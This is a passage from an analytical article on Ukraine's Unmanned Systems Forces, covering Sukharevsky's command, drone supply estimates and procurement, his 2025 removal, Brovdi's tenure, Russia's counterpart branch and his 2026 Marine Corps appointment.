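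By then Sukharevsky was warning that electronic warfare systems worth billions did not work against fibre-optic drones. He said in dev.ua's *We must use this technology to our advantage* that Ukraine had approved more than 14 of its own manufacturers of these drones in recent weeks. He also wanted diplomats to press other countries to limit Russia's supply of fibre.

### How many drones the army needed

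The army's needs below are estimated from Sukharevsky's figures for losses and daily use. The estimates assume 100 brigades, all fighting every day of the year at the same rate. The last row uses OSW's estimate of what a brigade needs.

| For each brigade | For 100 brigades over a year |
|---|---|
| 6 reconnaissance quadcopters lost a day | 219,000 |
| 6 lost in daylight and 6 at night | 438,000 |
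| 50 to 60 other drones, mainly FPVs, used a day | 1.8 to 2.2 million |
| 2,500 FPV drones needed a month | 3 million |

The first two rows differ because Sukharevsky gave two different figures. He told Ukrinform that a brigade lost six quadcopters per day of fighting, but he had told Kabachynskyi that it lost six in daylight and a similar number at night. Even the higher total is plausible. Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 light drones from China in 2024, according to OSW, mostly the kind soldiers use for reconnaissance or for dropping small explosives.

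The third row is based on Sukharevsky's old brigade, which used 1,500 to 1,800 FPV drones a month. OSW estimates that a brigade typically uses only several hundred. The row therefore shows roughly how many the army would have used if every brigade had used as many as his. It leaves out drone regiments, the intelligence services and training. His remark that a single pilot uses dozens of FPV drones a day must describe very busy days, because at that rate two or three pilots would have used up his whole brigade's supply.

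Ukraine says it made 2.2 million FPV drones in 2024, which would just cover the third row but not the fourth. OSW gives the same figure for drones of all types, so the FPV count may have been lower. Sukharevsky was pleased that spring that Ukraine was exceeding its official 2024 goal of one million drones, but that goal was only about half of what a hundred brigades like his would have used.

The army used drones heavily, but OSW estimates that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their target because of armour and jamming. Drones still accounted for much of the destruction the army inflicted. Sukharevsky told Reuters that, according to the commander-in-chief, they destroyed more than 60 percent of targets.

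That figure covers every drone crew in the army, most of which served in brigades outside Sukharevsky's command, so it could have been almost as high without the branch. Measuring the branch's contribution would require its own units' share, counted in the same way. Brovdi later said that the branch, with about 2 percent of the armed forces, accounted for about a third of all targets destroyed, according to Litnarovych, in *Ukraine’s USF Say Areas 1,500–2,000 km Inside Russia Are No Longer*. But he said this in April 2026, after the branch had taken in some of the army's best drone units, so that share cannot be applied to Sukharevsky's year.

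### People, munitions and procurement

In August 2024, Sukharevsky told Ukrinform that not enough people were willing to join. The branch also had no established officer training. By February 2025 he sounded more satisfied. In dev.ua's *The average age of people joining the Unmanned Systems Forces is 34*, he said his command had built a complete recruitment process in six months and that more than 80 percent of the people joining had higher education. Those are good signs about the recruits, but they don't show whether the branch had enough of them.

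Munitions were also in short supply. They usually reach units separately from the drones, so a crew can have plenty of drones and nothing to arm them with. Sukharevsky acknowledged to Reuters that Ukraine could not fully meet demand and that some units had begun making their own. One brigade could produce 6,000 to 10,000 a month. That is 200 to 330 a day, several times the number of drones his old brigade used daily, so the brigade making them was fighting on a much larger scale, using bomber drones that drop several munitions per flight, or supplying other units.

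On procurement, Sukharevsky worried that manufacturers would develop products the front no longer needed. Other people complained more sharply about bureaucracy, mostly after he had left, and their complaints suggest that the state itself was ordering many of the wrong drones.

Zhumadilov, whose agency is the main state buyer of drones, told Kobernyk that it bought the products and quantities on a list from the General Staff. He said nobody understood why one product was on the list and another was not. He also agreed that brigades had warehouses full of drones they had not ordered, some on radio frequencies that no longer worked in their area. The soldiers then had to modify these drones at their own expense and wait a long time for parts from China.

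Zhumadilov had an obvious interest in shifting blame from his agency to the General Staff, but others agreed with him. In LB.ua's *We have to invest our own funds* (2025), the volunteer Serhiy Sternenko says that 60 percent of the FPV drones bought by the state are unsuitable, and blames the General Staff's choices and delivery times of one to six months. The percentage is one campaigner's estimate, but the effect of the delay is plausible, since Russian jamming can change several times in six months.

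New rules in December 2024, halfway through Sukharevsky's command, required suppliers to certify their drones against technical standards. The aim was to reduce differences in quality between models. According to OSW, the rules also made procurement slower and created opportunities for corruption, because a sale now depended on having the right documents.

Better procurement would have made Sukharevsky's work with industry more useful. He could tell manufacturers what the front needed, but they had good reason to build whatever the General Staff would put on its list. On 7 July 2025, the month after he lost the command, the Defence Ministry began a trial that let ten brigades order FPV drones directly from manufacturers. Better procurement would still have left a shortage of money. Zhumadilov said in August 2025 that Ukraine could fund only half of its drone production capacity, according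 to LB.ua's *Arsen Zhumadilov* (2025).

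## His removal in June 2025 and what happened to the branch afterwards

Reports that Sukharevsky would lose his job appeared almost two months before he did. Militarnyi's *Commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces Sukharevsky is to be dismissed* cited sources in political and military circles who said that his dismissal had been under discussion for several months. He might instead command one of the army's newly created corps. Balachuk and Strashkulych (2025), in *Commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces may be dismissed*, repeated the story on 10 April. If the sources were right, the discussions began little more than half a year after he took the post.

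Ukrainian News' *AFU General Staff denies transfer of Unmanned Systems Forces Commander Sukharevskyi* quotes the General Staff's denial. The General Staff said it had considered him for a corps, along with other officers with extensive combat experience, but that he was not moving and was still doing his job. This confirmed part of the story but did not address whether anyone was discussing his dismissal. He was removed less than eight weeks later and did not get a corps.

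On 3 June 2025 Zelensky signed Decree 386/2025, which put Major Robert Brovdi in charge of the branch, according to Militarnyi's *Robert “Magyar” Brovdi to lead the Unmanned Systems Forces* (2025). A separate order dismissed Sukharevsky, as RBC-Ukraine reported in *Robert 'Madyar' Brovdi becomes Commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces*. RBC-Ukraine also presented the change as a resignation, in *Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces Commander resigns over 'strategic differences'*. Sukharevsky encouraged that reading by calling the end of his term an honest and professional decision. He may well have offered to resign, but formally the president removed him.

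Sukharevsky became deputy commander of Operational Command East, a regional headquarters, with orders to modernise it. This was a step down from running a whole branch. Zelensky changed several other commanders the same day. Most importantly, General Mykhailo Drapatyi took over the Joint Forces, which made him responsible for operations along the front. He had just resigned as head of the Ground Forces over a deadly Russian strike on a training camp.

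### Two explanations

Zelensky said that Brovdi's appointment meant a greater focus on combat, and that the army had to scale up what had worked in its best brigades. Ukrainian Military Pages' *President Removes Sukharevskyi from Position as Commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces* (2025) quotes both this statement and Sukharevsky's reply on Facebook, in which he wrote that he and the leadership now had different visions of the branch's future. He said he was proud of its first and hardest year, and listed the branch's own inventions and a new recruitment model among the results.

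The two explanations are compatible, but neither explains much. Sukharevsky had wanted the branch mainly to spread the methods of the best units, so this part of Zelensky's explanation hardly distinguishes Sukharevsky from his successor. The remark about combat is more informative because it suggests that Zelensky thought the command had spent too much of its effort on courses, manuals and recruitment, although he did not say so. Sukharevsky did not describe either vision or say whether by "the leadership" he meant Zelensky, the defence minister or Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief.

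Other accounts point to Sukharevsky's poor relations with Syrskyi. Soldiers told the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne anonymously that relations between the two had been tense from the start, and that the president had personally chosen Sukharevsky. According to Kyiv Independent's *Commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces replaced*, people close to both men said they avoided meeting face to face. Two analysts agreed on the record that the men did not get on. In NV's *Zelenskyy reshuffles top military command in major leadership shake-up* (2025), Roman Pohorilyi of DeepState, a Ukrainian group that maps the front, says that Syrskyi belongs to an older generation and that Sukharevsky thinks in more modern terms. Pavlo Narozhnyi, who runs a military charity, thought their values were too different for them to work together.

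These accounts describe a bad relationship, but none of these people named a decision about the branch on which the two men disagreed, so the substance of their dispute can only be inferred.

One possibility is that they disagreed about who should control the best drone units. In February 2025 Zelensky launched the Drone Line, a project to coordinate and expand five of the strongest units, and the Ground Forces got it instead of Sukharevsky's branch. Judging by Militarnyi's account, discussions about his dismissal had probably begun by then. Seventeen days after he left, the branch announced that it would share a commander with those units. The timing is consistent with such a disagreement, but it does not show which side he was on. He had said in 2024 that he did not want existing drone units under his command, though he might still have resented a rival project.

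### Brovdi takes over

Brovdi traded grain before the full-scale invasion. He volunteered for the territorial defence in the invasion's first days, and his drone unit, Magyar's Birds, grew from company size in 2022 to a full brigade by 2024, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Zelenskyy appoints new commanders of Air Assault Forces and Unmanned Systems Forces* (2025). The unit is named after his call sign, which refers to his Hungarian roots.

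OSW's *Personnel reshuffle at the top of the Ukrainian army* (2025) judged that Zelensky had picked Brovdi to please the public, and perhaps to calm frontline commanders unhappy with the high command. It also doubted that running a successful unit had prepared him for administrative work across the whole army. Pohorilyi, by contrast, saw Brovdi's battlefield experience as a big advantage and praised how he managed resources.

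OSW had a point, because much of the job Sukharevsky had designed was administrative. Brovdi also inherited problems that no commander of the branch could solve alone. Narozhnyi mentioned a shortage of qualified pilots. FPV drones were also scarce. The drone battalion of the 58th Brigade had used up to 100 a day in 2024 and was now receiving 200 to 300 a month.

### The branch takes in more combat units

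On 20 June 2025 the branch announced a new command group that combined all its units with those of the Drone Line. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine unites Unmanned Systems Forces with top 'Drone Line' units* reported that Brovdi would lead the group, which would have a single chain of command and a common approach to tactics. His old brigade was one of the Drone Line's founding members.

The announcement created a shared command but did not transfer units to the branch. The transfers came later, and K-2 and Magyar's Birds finished moving that September. These moves were the clearest departure from Sukharevsky's design.

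It was less of a reversal than it looks. In April 2025, while Sukharevsky was still in command, Militarnyi described the 59th Brigade, which he had led before his promotion, as an assault brigade of the branch. The whole infantry brigade moved, so its soldiers kept their drone crews. K-2 and Magyar's Birds were also independent formations before they joined, so no brigade lost its drone crews then.

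By November 2025 the branch made up 2 percent of the armed forces and accounted for 35 percent of the destruction and damage they inflicted on Russian personnel and other targets, according to the President of Ukraine's *Development of the Unmanned Systems Forces and Domestic Drone Production* (2025). If the armed forces have about 900,000 people, 2 percent is roughly 18,000, about six times the number Sukharevsky started with.

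Comparing the two percentages makes the branch look more effective than it is. The armed forces include medics, mechanics, clerks and air defence crews, few of whom are in a position to destroy Russian targets. Infantry holding a position also force enemy troops into the open, where drones can hit them, but the drone crews get the credit. Even so, a third of the total is a lot for one small organisation.

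Sukharevsky had won the basic argument for a separate branch. It was not folded back into the Ground Forces after his dismissal, and Zelensky told its commanders that it was one of the key branches of Ukraine's future army.

### Crimea and the missing 86 percent

In late June 2026 Ukraine began an offensive against Russian forces in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. Drones struck railway bridges, oil depots and the power supply. Brovdi told AP that the aim was to make the peninsula useless as a staging ground for the Russian army. His units had first destroyed more than 300 air defence assets, including radar stations and jamming equipment, to open a way in for the drones. He said that wherever Starlink worked, an average of three drones was now enough to destroy even a heavily defended target.

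The results are hard to check. Brovdi said Russia had launched only five missiles from Crimea in four recent large attacks, but AP could not verify this. He also expected Russian jamming to weaken Starlink to some degree, so the average of three may not last. The strikes on the power grid caused hardship for Ukrainians too, and Brovdi had twice apologised publicly to those living in Crimea.

He said his forces had just 14 percent of the equipment they would need to run the campaign at full capacity. That is about one seventh, so it is probably the same estimate as his claim that he could strike seven times as many targets with faster funding. The figure is relative to the needs of the full campaign, and does not mean that the branch as a whole had only 14 percent of its normal equipment. The estimate also seems to depend on strikes rising in proportion to equipment, which is optimistic because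 the branch would also need more trained crews and enough worthwhile targets.

Brovdi told an American news agency that Ukrainian factories could make the drones and that the only obstacle was late funding from allies. He had an obvious reason to tell American media this.

### The Ground Forces keep their own drones

Most of the army's drone crews never came under Brovdi's command. In October 2026 the Ground Forces presented their own directorate for unmanned systems, under Colonel Andrii Ostapenko. The directorate is responsible for developing the Ground Forces' drone units and for recruiting and training their personnel, according to Texty.org.ua's *У Сухопутних військах створили Дронові сили* (2026). It covers the drones of ordinary combat brigades, the drone units of the new corps, and ground robots.

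The Ground Forces call all this their "Drone Forces". Ostapenko said the name was an internal brand, not a separate branch. He also said his directorate would not duplicate the work of the Unmanned Systems Forces or compete with them, because it served the needs of the combat brigades.

At the same presentation, the Ground Forces said their system allowed drones to make up to 80 percent of the hits on enemy personnel and provide 70 percent of all reconnaissance, the Centre for Journalist Investigations reported in *В Сухопутных войсках создали Дроновые силы* (2026). The 80 percent is the share of killing and wounding done with drones, so it does not conflict with the branch's 35 percent, which is one organisation's share of what the armed forces destroy or damage.

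This arrangement fits Sukharevsky's wish to leave drones with the brigades, but not his plan for one command to organise training for the whole army. More than two years after the branch's founding, Ukraine still had no single command for its drones. The two organisations can probably divide the fighting sensibly, but recruitment will be harder to divide because both need people who can become good pilots.

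### Russia's drone branch

Russia also created a drone branch, about a year after Ukraine. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced the plan in December 2024, three months after the Ukrainian law, and President Vladimir Putin confirmed in June 2025 that work was under way. The branch's deputy commander declared it established on 12 November 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026). Putin named General Denis Lyamin as its commander in August 2026, DSnews.ua reported in *Росія створює свої сили безпілотних систем* (2026).

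The Kyiv Independent wrote that Putin was following in Ukraine's footsteps. The order of events makes imitation likely but doesn't prove it. The Russian branch has a similar name to Ukraine's, also covers air, sea and land, and is also supposed to develop tactics as well as fight. But Russia's defence ministry was already tightening its control over drone teams in 2024, and it might have created a central drone command without Ukraine's example.

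Russia's branch is also structured differently. In an analysis cited by Militarnyi, retired Polish colonel Ireneusz Kulesza traced the chain of command of eight Russian drone brigades. Five answer to military districts, the large regional commands that also supply Russia's groupings at the front. One belongs to the airborne forces, and the supreme commander holds two in reserve. The branch is also forming battalions inside artillery, engineering and chemical defence brigades.

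Russia has therefore centralised supply and tactics while tying most of the brigades Kulesza traced to the regional commands that fight on each part of the front. Brovdi's command group put Ukraine's best drone units in one chain of command under a drone officer. The Russian arrangement should make it easier for drone crews to work with nearby infantry and artillery, but harder to move the best crews quickly to another sector. Kulesza worked from outside and could not confirm where several other brigades fit, so this account may change.

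### The Marine Corps

On 21 July 2026, during street protests over the removal of the defence minister, Zelensky dismissed Syrskyi and made Drapatyi commander-in-chief, according to OSW's *Change of commander-in-chief of the Armed Forces of Ukraine* (2026). On 4 December 2026, after a report from Drapatyi, Zelensky announced that he had approved Sukharevsky's return to senior command as commander of the Marine Corps. Syrskyi's departure presumably made this easier, though Zelensky did not give it as a reason.

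Sukharevsky knew the marines well, because the battalion he had led until 2021 was one of theirs.

Zelensky gave him three tasks, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Вадима Сухаревського призначено командувачем морської піхоти ЗСУ* (2026): keep the marines' fighting spirit strong, bring in more technology and better supplies, and carry out new active operations. Zelensky did not specify the technology. He expected quick and tangible results, according to 24 Kanal's *Зеленський погодив призначення Героя України Сухаревського командувачем морської піхоти* (2026).
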